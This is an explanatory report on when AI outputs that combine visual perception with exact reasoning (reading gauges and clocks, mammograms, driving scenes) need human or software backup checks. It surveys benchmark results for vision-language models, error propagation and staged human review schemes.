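# Human oversight of AI in tasks that combine perception and precise reasoning: when backup checks are needed

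## Which tasks are these, and what is a backup check?

Some AI outputs depend on both seeing something correctly, such as the needle on a dial, a shadow on a scan or a person at the kerb, and deriving an exact answer or action from it. In 2025 Rohit Saxena, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, said that tasks which "mix perception with precise reasoning" still call for "rigorous testing" and "fallback logic", and often for "a human in the loop" as well. Live Science reported the remark in *AI models can't tell time or read a calendar, study reveals*, alongside a small test from *Lost in Time* (Saxena, Gema and Minervini, 2025). The best of the seven vision-language models tested (AI models that take images or video as well as text and answer in text) read fewer than a quarter of the pictured clocks exactly. Newer models have since replaced those seven, but Saxena was describing a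 kind of task that still exists.

Rigorous testing means measuring how often and how badly a system errs on cases like those it will handle, before anyone relies on it. An operator cannot tell from the resulting error rate whether the current reading is wrong.

Fallback logic covers that gap by setting what the system does when an output is missing or doubtful, or when a check rejects it. The system might take another picture, switch to a second sensor, slow down, or call a person. Somebody has to build these responses into the system. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) is a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. It lists as a common false assumption the idea that automated systems will hand unusual cases to people. A system can register high uncertainty and still carry on if it has no mechanism for handing over.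 As an example of a better design, the briefing describes a benefits system that alerts an official when someone's income records conflict with the income they declared.

In everyday speech, and probably in Saxena's usage, a "human in the loop" is any person who checks what the machine produces. Specialists use the phrase more narrowly, and the difference matters when timing is a factor.

In a backup check, software, a second instrument or a person tests an AI output before or while it takes effect. A reviewer is a person who does this and can change or stop the output.

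### The perception step and the reasoning step

Reading a round pressure gauge, for example, takes a perception step and a reasoning step. The perception step extracts from the image where the needle points, where the scale begins and ends, what the tick marks stand for, and which unit the dial shows. The reasoning step derives the answer from those facts by rule or arithmetic. If the scale runs from 0 to 10 bar over 270 degrees and the needle is 81 degrees past zero, the pressure is 81/270 × 10 = 3 bar.

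*Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind robotics model that works in much this way. It zooms in on the dial, marks points on it, runs code to estimate proportions and intervals, and then uses general knowledge to interpret the result. Real instruments are harder to read than the textbook dial because some gauges have several needles for different decimal places, and the camera's angle distorts the apparent level of liquid in a sight glass.

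Radiologists made the same distinction long before they had AI to check. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) divides errors in reading mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, into perception errors, where the radiologist does not recognise an abnormality that is there, and interpretation errors, where the radiologist sees it but underestimates how serious it is. In one of the paper's cases, a radiologist in 2015 saw coarse specks of calcium in a 43-year-old woman's right breast and judged them benign. Five years later, a different radiologist noticed that the specks had slowly multiplied, and a biopsy found ductal carcinoma in situ, a cancer still confined to the milk ducts. The first radiologist had made an interpretation error, which is the less common kind. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* puts perceptual errors at 60–80% of radiologists'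 mistakes and errors of understanding at 20–40%.

The mammogram example is a slightly loose fit for the definition because no formula determines whether a cluster of specks warrants recalling the patient. The reasoning step is a judgement based on criteria, so nobody can verify it by redoing a calculation.

When a car approaches a pedestrian, the perception step has to identify the shape ahead as a person and estimate their distance and direction of movement. The reasoning step works out whether the two paths will cross and how hard to brake. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres per second and needs about another 14 metres to stop when braking firmly on a dry road (at 7 metres per second squared). If someone steps out 30 metres ahead, the car must start braking within roughly 1.2 seconds to stop in time. Even perfect braking rules don't help if the perception step misses the pedestrian.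 The EDPS recalls the fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky.

### Small errors and late corrections

How much an error matters depends on two quantities. The tolerance is the largest error an output can have and still be fit for its use. The time budget is the time between the first sign of an error and the moment when nobody can prevent the harm. A use is precision-critical when the tolerance is small, and time-sensitive when a late correction is worthless.

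Both depend on how the reading is used, so the same model reading the same gauge can face quite different demands. Suppose the model reads 3.0 bar when the true pressure is 3.3. In a monthly log of a healthy system, the error hardly matters. If the operator has to open a relief valve at 3.2, the error hides that the pressure has already passed that limit.

A screening mammogram is precision-critical, since the sign of cancer may be a few faint specks, but it isn't time-sensitive, because a second radiologist can usually look at it the next day. The car is both precision-critical and time-sensitive. More ordinary uses can be time-sensitive too. The University of Edinburgh's *Most AI struggles to read clocks and calendars* mentions scheduling assistants, autonomous robots and tools for people with visual impairments. If a phone misreads the station clock for a blind traveller, the correction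 has to come before the train leaves.

The usual advice to match checking to the stakes is sensible, but checking also has to fit the time available. A checklist from the EDPS (2026) calls for more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where automated processing puts people's rights at high risk, and allows lighter approaches where the risk is low. A person cannot approve a high-risk output that has to be checked within one second. Either software has to do the checking, or someone has to restrict the system beforehand so that this situation rarely arises.

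### Why chained steps need care

Suppose the perception step is right 95% of the time, and the reasoning step is right 99% of the time when it starts from correct facts. One reading is then right with probability 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405, or about 94%. If a robot reads twenty gauges on a round of a plant, and the readings are independent, all twenty are right with probability 0.9405²⁰, or about 29%. On average, a round contains about 1.2 wrong readings, and the list of readings doesn't show which ones are wrong.

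Improving the perception step would help more than improving the reasoning step. Perfect reasoning would increase the chance of a flawless round only from 29% to 36%, while raising the perception step from 95% to 99%, with reasoning unchanged, would increase it to 67%.

This calculation rests on two assumptions, and real systems violate both. The first is that a wrong perception always produces a wrong answer. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), a test of how such models read measuring instruments, reports frequent "error cancellation". In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged the subdivisions on a measuring cylinder but still gave the correct number because a later mistake happened to offset the first. Accuracy on final answers can therefore exceed the product of the two steps' accuracies. It also overstates the system's reliability, because there is no reason to expect the errors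 to cancel on the next cylinder.

The 29% figure also assumes that errors are independent, but glare, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar make of gauge can spoil many readings in the same round. In the extreme case, where errors always occur together, 94% of rounds have no errors and the other 6% have every reading wrong. The average number of wrong readings per round is still 1.2. The 29% therefore illustrates the risk of long chains more than it predicts how any particular robot will perform. A forecast would require knowing how that robot's errors cluster.

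### Who or what can check, and when

The simplest check is a software rule. It can redo the arithmetic, reject a value outside the scale, or flag a gauge reading that jumps from 3 bar to 9 bar in a moment. These rules are good at catching slips in the reasoning step, but they miss nearly all plausible misperceptions, such as a reading of 3.0 bar when the gauge shows 3.3.

A second sensor checks the perception step using a different physical method, such as an electronic pressure transmitter on the same pipe or a radar beside the car's camera. It costs money, and someone has to decide in advance what happens when the two readings disagree.

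A second model that checks the same picture is easier to add. If two models each misread 6% of gauges and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 0.35% of readings, and most of the other errors would show up as disagreements. If glare makes both models misread the same gauges, the second model catches few errors and mainly makes people more confident in the readings.

A person brings context that these other checks lack, but is slow. Hospitals have long had people check each other's work. At Chotai's institution, two readers independently interpret every screening mammogram. In one 41-year-old woman, the second reader caught a distortion that the other had not reported, visible in only one of the two standard views, and it was an invasive cancer. Software can also act as the second reader. Chotai and colleagues show a mammogram that a radiologist passed as normal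 on a busy day, in which a detection program then flagged an area that also proved to be an invasive cancer. Both cases show that a second look can catch a missed cancer, but they were chosen for teaching, so they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

A check before use can mean testing a system before release or holding each output until someone approves it. A check during use runs while the system acts and can interrupt it. After use, a reviewer can go through all the outputs or a sample of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes real-time from systemic oversight by what the intervention changes. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient exercises real-time oversight, while a designer who watches performance drift over many cases and eventually retrains the system exercises systemic oversight. A review after use mainly benefits people whose cases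 come later, because the output has usually taken effect by then.

The common labels for the human role make similar distinctions. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person *in the loop* approves each decision, a person *on the loop* monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Each role has a weakness. Approving every case is slow and becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Monitoring needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. Reviews of overall results catch harm to individuals late.

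Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) classifies human involvement differently, by its causal role. A human is in the loop if the system can't produce an output without them, and on the loop if it would run without them but they can prevent, change or override what it does. They define oversight as the corrective role, so a clerk who signs every form without reading it is in the loop but provides no oversight. This distinction is useful because a required signature proves that a person was present, but not that they would ever have stopped anything.

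A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 uses most of these timings in turn. An app from Nolla Health scans a patient's face from five angles, combines the scan with a questionnaire and prescribes acne treatment. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For up to 500 patients in the next stage, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that was escalated or involved a side effect. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

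By the last stage, a wrong prescription that causes no visible trouble has about a one in ten chance of being seen by a physician. The company argues that this is acceptable because acne treatment is well understood and low-risk. Requirements can be stricter when the stakes are higher. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests, and more than 99% over the next 1,000, in a separate pilot where the company Legion uses AI to handle prescription renewals. As a fallback, the system must also pass the patient to a human clinician immediately if it detects suicidality, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks.

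### Automation bias and its opposite

Agreement rates like these are imperfect evidence that the AI is right, because a physician who sees its prescription before forming an opinion may agree only because it is already there.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Skitka's *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, defines two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. For example, a radiologist looks less carefully at a mammogram because the software marked nothing on it, and misses a tumor. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's advice without checking it against other information, or even when that information plainly contradicts it. For example, an operator writes down the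 3.0 bar shown on a screen although the dial beside it reads 3.3. A related problem is complacency, or monitoring a machine too little. Parasuraman and Manzey's research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), finds complacency in both novices and experts, and finds that simple practice does not overcome it.

People also make the opposite error, under-reliance (also called disuse), when they ignore or reject correct automated outputs. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) attributes this to people overrating their own ability, or distrusting machines because of past errors, opaque workings or a general discomfort with automation. The most direct result of under-reliance is a false override, in which a reviewer changes a correct output into a wrong one.

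False overrides can easily cancel the benefit of a check because correct outputs far outnumber wrong ones. Of 1,000 gauge readings from the system above, about 940 are right and 60 are wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of the wrong readings removes 30 errors, but spoiling 5% of the right ones adds 47. The plant then has 77 wrong readings, compared with 60 if nobody had reviewed them. At that catch rate, the reviewer breaks even by spoiling about 3% of the correct readings. A catch rate alone therefore can't show whether a reviewer helps, which is why *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) says that any test of people's ability to catch AI errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone.

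## How accurately do current AI systems read instruments, diagrams and images?

That example assumed the gauge reader was right 94% of the time. In published tests, vision-language models score anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what they have to read, the scoring method and the model version. The best model now matches people at reading printed text, but the best published scores on clocks and gauges are far below 94%. Nobody appears to have published clock or gauge tests of the newest models.

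### Clocks and calendars

In early 2025, Saxena and colleagues tested seven models on images of 62 analogue clocks and ten yearly calendars. The clocks had six styles, including Roman numerals, black dials and arrow-shaped hands, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the time exactly. Gemini 2.0 did best on the clocks, reading 14 of them (22.58%) correctly. The models also answered six questions about each calendar, such as the weekday of Christmas or of the 153rd day of the year. OpenAI's o1 answered 80% of the calendar questions correctly but read only 3 of the 62 clocks.

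Exact matching counts an answer one second off the same as an answer five hours off, but the average errors were also large. Two times on a 12-hour dial are at most six hours apart, so random guesses miss by three hours on average. Three of the seven models missed by about that much, and Gemini 2.0 missed by about an hour and 48 minutes. All seven models misread the clocks showing exactly two, four and five o'clock.

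ClockBench, a larger test that Alek Safar released in September 2025, has 180 clocks in 36 designs and asks four questions about each clock. Safar made the clocks from scratch and kept the full set private so that companies couldn't train their models on it. Clocks with only an hour hand have a wider margin for error, and 37 of the 180 show impossible times, which the model should notice. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 11 models, at 13.3%, while five people averaged 89.1%. People's median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from one hour to about three hours.

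Scores then rose quickly. An undated ranking on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page lists Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL first, with 39.4%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a top score of 50.6% in March 2026, for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, compared with about 90% for people.

Part of this rise probably comes from a change in scoring. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3% at launch and 18.9% in the later ranking. The launch percentages are consistent with scoring only the 143 valid clocks, and the later ones with scoring all 180, which suggests that models now get credit for spotting an impossible time. If so, a program that called every clock invalid would score 21%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scoring change can't explain a jump to 50.6%, but it makes the starting point look lower than it was.

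General ability is a poor guide to clock reading. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on which model's answers they prefer, but it scored 8.9% on ClockBench. Even closely related versions of a model can differ a lot. One version of Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4%, while another version that reasons at length before answering scored 14.4%. A buyer therefore needs to know which version a score refers to.

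### Gauges, still and moving

MeasureBench, introduced in *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, covers a much wider range of instruments. Its 2,442 pictures show 26 kinds, including pressure gauges, rulers, measuring cylinders and water meters. About half are photographs and the rest are computer-generated. Each picture has a range of acceptable readings, so for a gauge showing 64 psi, any answer from 62 to 66 may count as correct.

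Gemini 2.5 Pro again led, this time among 18 models from 2025, with 30.2% on the photographs and 26.3% on the generated images. Its results on photographs depended heavily on the type of display:

| Type of display | Correct readings |
|---|---|
| Digits | 80.2% |
| Dial with one or more pointers | 31.5% |
| Scale without a pointer, such as a ruler | 21.9% |
| Several displays combined, such as a dial caliper | 3.8% |

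Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right unit for 96.2% of the photographs. That makes its errors harder to spot, because a wrong reading in psi looks just like a right one. It read 80.2% of digital displays correctly, even though reading them takes almost no reasoning.

Needles in a working plant often move while someone is reading them. *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models read moving instruments, using the 54 videos of the Dynamic Gauge Dataset. A testing machine drove three instruments at known speeds: a circular dial, a linear depth gauge and a vernier gauge, which has a second sliding scale for fine readings. The reading rises steadily in some videos, falls steadily in others, and rises and then falls in the rest. The videos also show a running digital stopwatch, which all the models could read almost perfectly.

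To pass, a model needed an average error of at most 5%, normalised for the instrument, and a correlation of at least 0.95 between its readings and the true values. Correlation measures whether the readings rise and fall with the true values. A model that always reported half the true value would have a perfect correlation, so the test also needs the error limit.

GPT-5.4 Thinking passed in only two configurations, with the linear depth gauge opening steadily and with it closing steadily. GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash failed in every configuration. In one example with the dial, all four models read the starting value correctly, but only GPT-5.4 Thinking then followed the needle. Gemini 3 Pro reported a constant value. In a plant, that could be the most dangerous kind of error, because a constant reading looks like a stable process.

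Good lighting, good camera angles and simple movements favoured the models. The pass mark wasn't especially strict either. If 5% means 5% of the full scale, it allows an average error of 0.5 bar on a 0–10 bar gauge, more than the 0.3 bar that mattered in the relief-valve example. On the other hand, the dataset has only one instrument of each type, and the researchers tested general models without training them on gauges.

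### GPT-6 Astra across 34 visual skills

OpenAI has since released stronger models. In September 2026, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested GPT-6 Astra on 55 benchmarks covering 34 visual skills, alongside Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8-Max and Muse Spark 1.3. They compared the results with published human scores where these existed, and with the best specialist program or earlier general model. These are Astra's scores on the skills that matter most for reading instruments, diagrams and images:

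| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | People | Specialist or earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 98.1 | 98.0 | – |
| Documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 | – |
| Mathematical problems with pictures | 92.5 | 78.7 | – |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 | – |
| Questions about driving scenes | 80.8 | 88.1 | 73.1 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 | – |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 | 61.1 |
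| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 | 57.1 |
| Depth (error, lower is better) | 0.63 | – | 0.44 |
| 3D reconstruction (error, lower is better) | 1.40 | – | 0.61 |

All six systems beat the human score on documents and charts, and on mathematical problems with pictures. Only Astra reached the human score on reading text, but even the lowest of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 93.8. The human scores come from different benchmarks with different participants, so a lead of a tenth of a point is not meaningful. The gap in counting is large enough to matter, since Astra got about one count in six wrong and people got about one in seventeen wrong.

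Astra's worst result in the table is on microscope images of tissue. It could often find and outline the cell nuclei but had trouble telling one type from another, and the other five systems scored even lower. On questions about medical images, however, Astra scored 86.0, compared with 81.5 for the best earlier model. A hospital that looked only at Astra's score on those questions would badly overestimate how well it reads tissue slides.

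There are no human scores for depth and reconstruction, so Astra is compared with specialist programs. On depth, which is how far each point in the picture is from the camera, Astra's error was about 1.4 times the specialist program's. On reconstruction, which means building a three-dimensional model from several views, its error was about 2.3 times the specialist program's.

Rasheed and colleagues describe the pattern as a contrast between "semantic competence" and "perceptual precision", or roughly between understanding what a picture contains and measuring it. A model can understand a picture despite small visual errors. For example, it can misjudge a needle's angle by eight degrees and still say correctly that the dial is a pressure gauge and that the pressure is in the green zone. But if the dial spreads 10 bar over 270 degrees, the same error puts the model's reading off by about 0.3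 bar.

A system can score well at finding objects in a picture and still be imprecise in the same way. Astra scored 89.1 on detecting objects, well above the specialist program's 78.4. In that test, a box drawn around an object counts as a hit if the area it shares with the correct box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A box of exactly the right size can therefore be off to one side by a third of its width and still count. That is accurate enough to find a gauge on a wall, but reading the gauge requires much more precision.

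Image restoration can produce a convincing picture that is unfaithful to the original. Astra, working with an image-generating model, was given a dark photograph of a bowling alley to brighten. The result looked plausible, but four pins had become five, an empty lane had gained pins and the lane number had changed. Anyone who counted the pins in the brightened picture would get a wrong answer, however carefully they counted.

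The 55 benchmarks include no dedicated test of clocks or gauges. Reading a gauge draws on some of Astra's strengths, such as reading numerals and doing arithmetic, and on its weak point, judging exact position. Astra would very likely beat GPT-5.4 on ClockBench, but the study gives no basis for estimating the margin.

### Three harder tests

Models did much worse on other tests from the second half of 2026. In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a set of 85 puzzles that require looking back at the picture repeatedly. The solver might have to count separate patches of grassland in an aerial view, follow a tangled rope and list the labels along it, or find every scrap of cloth that matches a template. Three people solved 96.1% on average and took about 34 seconds per puzzle. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, or nine puzzles. Gemini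 3.5 Flash solved 8.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 5.9% and Claude Fable 5 3.5%.

Some of these puzzles resemble real work. Following a rope through its crossings is much like following a wire through a circuit diagram, so a high score on charts doesn't mean that a model can read every kind of diagram. In two of the tasks, the model had to say where two panels differed. At its three highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.5 missed every real difference and raised no false alarms, so a factory inspection that worked this way would pass every faulty part.

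*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) collected 2,876 short questions about pictures and kept only those that three ordinary annotators had all answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the eight models tested, with 65.6%, ahead of Qwen 3.8-Max with 63.9%. Astra's scores ranged from 89.9% on recognising shapes to 27.5% on counting, and no other model did better on counting.

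The same test shows how quickly such results go out of date. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.2% overall. On tracing lines it scored 28%, while Astra scored 84%. The very low scores on ActiveVision for following ropes and paths come from GPT-5.5 and other models of that generation, so newer models might do considerably better.

*MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), also from November, had ten models draw their answers instead of stating them. The 54 tasks include outlining glands in a tissue image, marking defects on a circuit board and separating shadows from surfaces. The model looks at the picture and writes a program that draws the result. The program has no access to the picture, so the model can't use image-processing software to analyze it. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest with 65.2 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 60.2 each.

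The results support the view that models are better at understanding images than at measuring them. On the same tasks, every model scored 14 to 36 points higher for getting the rough content right than for getting the exact pixels right. Specialist programs scored far higher than the general models on some tasks. In one test on images of the retina, a specialist program scored 97.5 and the best general model scored 18.8.

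All ten models also did worse on the 14 tasks with real images than on the 40 with computer-generated ones. Gemini 4 Argon scored 40.8 on the real images and 73.8 on the generated ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 25.4 and 72.4. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't prove that the real images caused the lower scores. The real-image scores are still more relevant for anyone who plans to use a model on photographs from an industrial plant.

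### Why the scores disagree

GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7 on counting and 98.1 on reading text in the September study, but 27.5 and 58.0 in HumanSightBench. The model is the same in both, so the differences must come from the tests.

The choice of questions probably matters most. After checking that people could answer each question, Su and colleagues removed those that models already answered reliably. Suppose a model counts correctly in 827 of 1,000 ordinary pictures. If the testers discard 760 of those 827, the model gets 67 of the remaining 240 right, so its score falls from 83% to 28% although its ability hasn't changed. The real benchmark didn't start from those 1,000 pictures, but the calculation shows how much selection alone can lower a score. The benchmark's 27.5% is useful for finding weaknesses but a poor estimate of how often Astra miscounts in everyday use.

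Other tests involve milder versions of the same choice. Tang and colleagues adjusted the difficulty of their computer-generated tasks so that one model, Kimi K3, would score between 25 and 65 in trial runs. A top score of 65 therefore partly reflects this adjustment. Rasheed and colleagues also preferred benchmarks that current models hadn't mastered, so even their more favourable results may understate performance on easy material.

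Scoring rules also differ. ActiveVision gives no credit for a count of 11 when the answer is 12. MarrBench gives partial credit, which can seem generous to a user. In one of its tasks, a circuit board has two defects, a solder bridge and an unusually thin trace. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each earned about 54 points for marking only the bridge, but a factory relying on either answer would ship the board with the thin trace.

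HumanSightBench is lenient in a different way, because it counts a question as solved if the model gets it right at least once in three attempts. In one picture with 106 matching rings, Astra counted 56, 78 and 121. Had one of those answers been 106, the question would have counted as solved, although a user would not have known which answer to trust. If every attempt at every question had the same independent chance p of success, Astra's score of 65.6% would mean that 1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.656, so p would be about 30%. If Astra instead got the same questions right every time, its accuracy on a single attempt would be 65.6%. The true figure should lie between these two. For counting, the same calculation gives a range from about 10% to 27.5%.

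Access to tools can change the result more than a new model does. When Zhang and colleagues let Claude Fable 5 write and run its own image-processing code, its score on ActiveVision rose from 3.5% to 50.6%. GPT-5.5 with code reached 37.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 24.7%. If a product includes such tools, the score with tools is the relevant one for its users. However, with tools the systems took 12 to 15 minutes per puzzle, which may be fine for a monthly gauge log but is too slow for a blind traveller trying to catch a train.

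### What to expect in late 2026

A reasonable starting assumption is that the best models read clearly printed text, ordinary documents and charts about as well as people do. This assumption is much less safe for odd lettering, damaged labels and less common languages, which HumanSightBench includes.

In the best published results on pointers and scales, models read about half of ClockBench's clocks and less than a third of MeasureBench's photographs correctly, and passed on one of three moving instruments. Stronger models have since overtaken all of these and may well read instruments much better. Until someone tests the newer models on instruments, an operator has no good reason to assume that they read a dial to within a few per cent, and should plan for a backup check wherever the tolerance is that small.

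Counting, tracing lines and comparing two similar images also call for caution, even though people find them easy. A model that explains a picture well may still be unreliable at these tasks. For tissue slides, retinal images and exact distances, a specialist program is often better, perhaps with a general model to interpret its output.

These results are about general models. Conventional gauge-reading software, which finds the edges of the dial and the needle and calculates the angle, can be very reliable on the gauge it was built for, but tends to fail when the setting changes. Fu and colleagues recommend using it for the measurement and keeping the vision-language model for tasks such as recognising the instrument. These tests also didn't include Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the gauge-reading robotics model, so their scores aren't evidence against it.

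People make mistakes on these tasks too. They misread about one in ten of ClockBench's clocks, got 6% of counts wrong in the September study and scored 82 on the microscope images. But their typical error on the clocks was three minutes, while the models were often hours off. A person glancing at the same dial is therefore a good check against large errors, but a weaker one when the tolerance is very small.

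## Where do the errors come from, and how does a small misreading grow?

When a vision-language model reads a clock, the same small error in judging an angle can have a larger effect on the time, depending on which hand it misjudges. The minute hand moves 6 degrees a minute, while the hour hand moves only half a degree. Misjudging the minute hand by 6 degrees therefore puts the time off by one minute, but if the model works out the time from the hour hand, the same error puts it off by 12 minutes.

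Both errors are proportional to the misreading, so halving the misreading halves the error. Other errors are not proportional. At 12:20, the hour hand is 10 degrees past the twelve and the minute hand points at the four. A model that mixes up the hands reads the four as the hour, sees the other hand near the twelve, and answers 4:00. It may have judged the direction of both hands well, but its answer is 3 hours and 40 minutes off.

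A rule that the two hands must agree with each other would rarely catch the swap. With the hands swapped, the clock shows a little under 4:02, when the hour hand should be at 120.8 degrees. It is at 120, so a program would have to measure the hand to within a degree to detect the error. Swapped hands form a valid time roughly every five minutes, so the model has to tell the hands apart by length or thickness.

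A small misreading can also push a value over a boundary. At 10:58, the hour hand is one degree short of the eleven. If a model reads it as one degree past the eleven and takes the minutes from the other hand, it answers 11:58, so a 2-degree error becomes a one-hour error. A rule that the hour hand must be close to the next number at 58 minutes past would help here. Meters with a separate needle for each decimal digit carry the same risk. If the thousands needle sits just below the 4 and the model reads 4 instead of 3, the total is off by 1,000.

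Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, found another jump when models ranked angles by size. Claude Opus 4.7 read a 351-degree angle as about 10 degrees because it measured the angle on the wrong side of the two lines. When the researchers shaded the correct side, the model read it as about 350 degrees.

Jumps are more dangerous than proportional errors because their size doesn't depend on the size of the misreading. A safety margin of 0.5 bar can absorb a needle misjudged by a few degrees, but not a reading that is 6 bar off. Averaging doesn't solve the problem either. Nine readings of 12:20 and one of 4:00 average to 12:42. The median would still be 12:20, but only if fewer than half of the readings jump. Software can often flag a jump, though, when there are earlier readings to compare it with.

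### Does training on clocks carry over to unfamiliar ones?

In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's April 2025 model GPT-4.1 on three kinds of computer-drawn clock: normal clocks, clocks with a distorted dial like the melting watches in Salvador Dalí's paintings, and clocks with thinner hands with arrowheads. They measured the average error over 150 random times, trained the model on 300 more examples of each kind, and measured again.

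| Clock | Average error before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 min 52 s | 34 s | 85% |
| Distorted dial | 23 min 1 s | 13 min 4 s | 43% |
| Thin hands with arrowheads | 62 min 7 s | 48 min 14 s | 22% |

The arrowhead hands caused more error than the distorted dial, mainly because the model mistook one hand for the other. Before training, GPT-4.1 confused the hands on 45 of the 144 arrowhead clocks that the researchers could classify. Its average error was 2 hours and 48 minutes on those 45 clocks, which account for 84% of the total error, and about 15 minutes on the other 99. The model never confused the hands on the normal clocks.

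The thin hands weren't much harder to see. When researchers showed GPT-4.1 a dial with only an hour hand and asked which mark it pointed to, the average error was 6.5 degrees for a normal hand and 8.1 degrees for one with an arrowhead. The researchers suspect the model had learned to identify the hands by thickness.

Training carries over to new times on a familiar clock. GPT-4o, an earlier model, consistently failed on normal clocks before training, but afterwards it read most new times fairly well. Skill carries over much less easily to a new design. GPT-4.1 could already read normal clocks, but that helped little with arrowhead clocks. The 22% improvement isn't evidence of transfer, because the training included arrowhead clocks.

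This is one model from 2025, but dial design still mattered for some models in 2026. Chen and colleagues compared bare dials with dials showing the numbers 1 to 12. When Claude Opus 4.7 gave a time, it was within five minutes on 10.6% of the bare dials and 28.6% of the numbered ones. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 58.2% and 82.5%. When GPT-5.4 mini gave a time, about 90% of its answers were right on either dial, but it gave no time for 34% of the bare clocks.

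Training data can also bias a model toward one answer. In the instrument tests of *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" for 73% of the clock photographs, and GPT-5 did so for more than 20%. Clock pictures on the internet very often show 10:10. Some of the clocks in the test may have shown it too, but far fewer than 73%. Improving image quality won't help much when a model's answer barely depends on the image.

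### Seeing correctly and still getting it wrong

With clocks, most errors occur in extracting the facts from the picture. Liu (2026), in *Seeing vs. Counting*, found the opposite for small diagrams. Most of the test pictures showed points joined by lines. A typical question was how many routes lead from one corner to the opposite corner without visiting any point twice. The model first had to write down which points were connected, so Liu could score perception separately from the answer.

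The main model, Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low reasoning setting, answered 144 of 392 questions incorrectly. In 115 of those cases, it had transcribed the diagram exactly. It also failed the other 29 questions when Liu replaced the picture with a correct text description, so reading the diagram correctly might not have been enough to prevent those errors either.

The reasoning step was hard because the answers can be very large. One drawing of 20 points has 200 such routes and 324,268 ways of connecting all the points without forming a loop. Each tenfold increase in the answer divided the odds of an exact result by about 2.4.

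Letting the model write a program removed most of this difficulty but exposed another, which was reading the lines from the picture accurately. On larger grids, of 7 by 7 to 10 by 10 points, the model's programs solved 57 of 60 questions when Liu supplied an exact list of the lines, but only 6 when the model had to work from the picture in a single request. In a separate set of 96 large grids, the model missed 2.8% of the horizontal lines and 0.8% of the vertical ones when it looked at the picture once. A 10 by 10 grid has about 150 lines, so the model would miss two or three of them on average. Missing one is enough to make the count wrong. For example, a square has two routes between opposite corners, but the model finds only one if it misses a side.

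*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) covers a very different kind of task, with 522 questions about everyday photographs and videos. One question shows a Walmart storefront and asks whether the letter T would land on the stop sign if it fell straight down. GPT-6 Astra answered yes because the two line up in the picture, but the stop sign isn't actually beneath the letter.

The researchers sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by cause. For photographs, 66% of the failures were perceptual. The models misjudged sizes, distances or which way something was facing, mistook one object or person for another, or assumed that things overlapping in the picture were aligned in real space. Most of the other failures involved something that the scene only implied. Across photographs and videos together, faulty reasoning from correct facts accounted for just 5%.

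Both results can be true because the two tests are hard in different ways. Liu's smaller drawings are easy to read, but the counting is laborious. Guo and colleagues excluded every question that needed calculation or expert knowledge, so there was little reasoning to get wrong. In Liu's experiment with programs, reading the drawings became the main source of error for the same model once code did the counting. A pressure gauge needs only a division and a multiplication, so its errors should come mostly from perception. A complicated wiring diagram could be hard both to read and to reason about.

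The 66% is an estimate, because Claude Opus 5 inferred the causes of the errors from the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, without seeing the picture.

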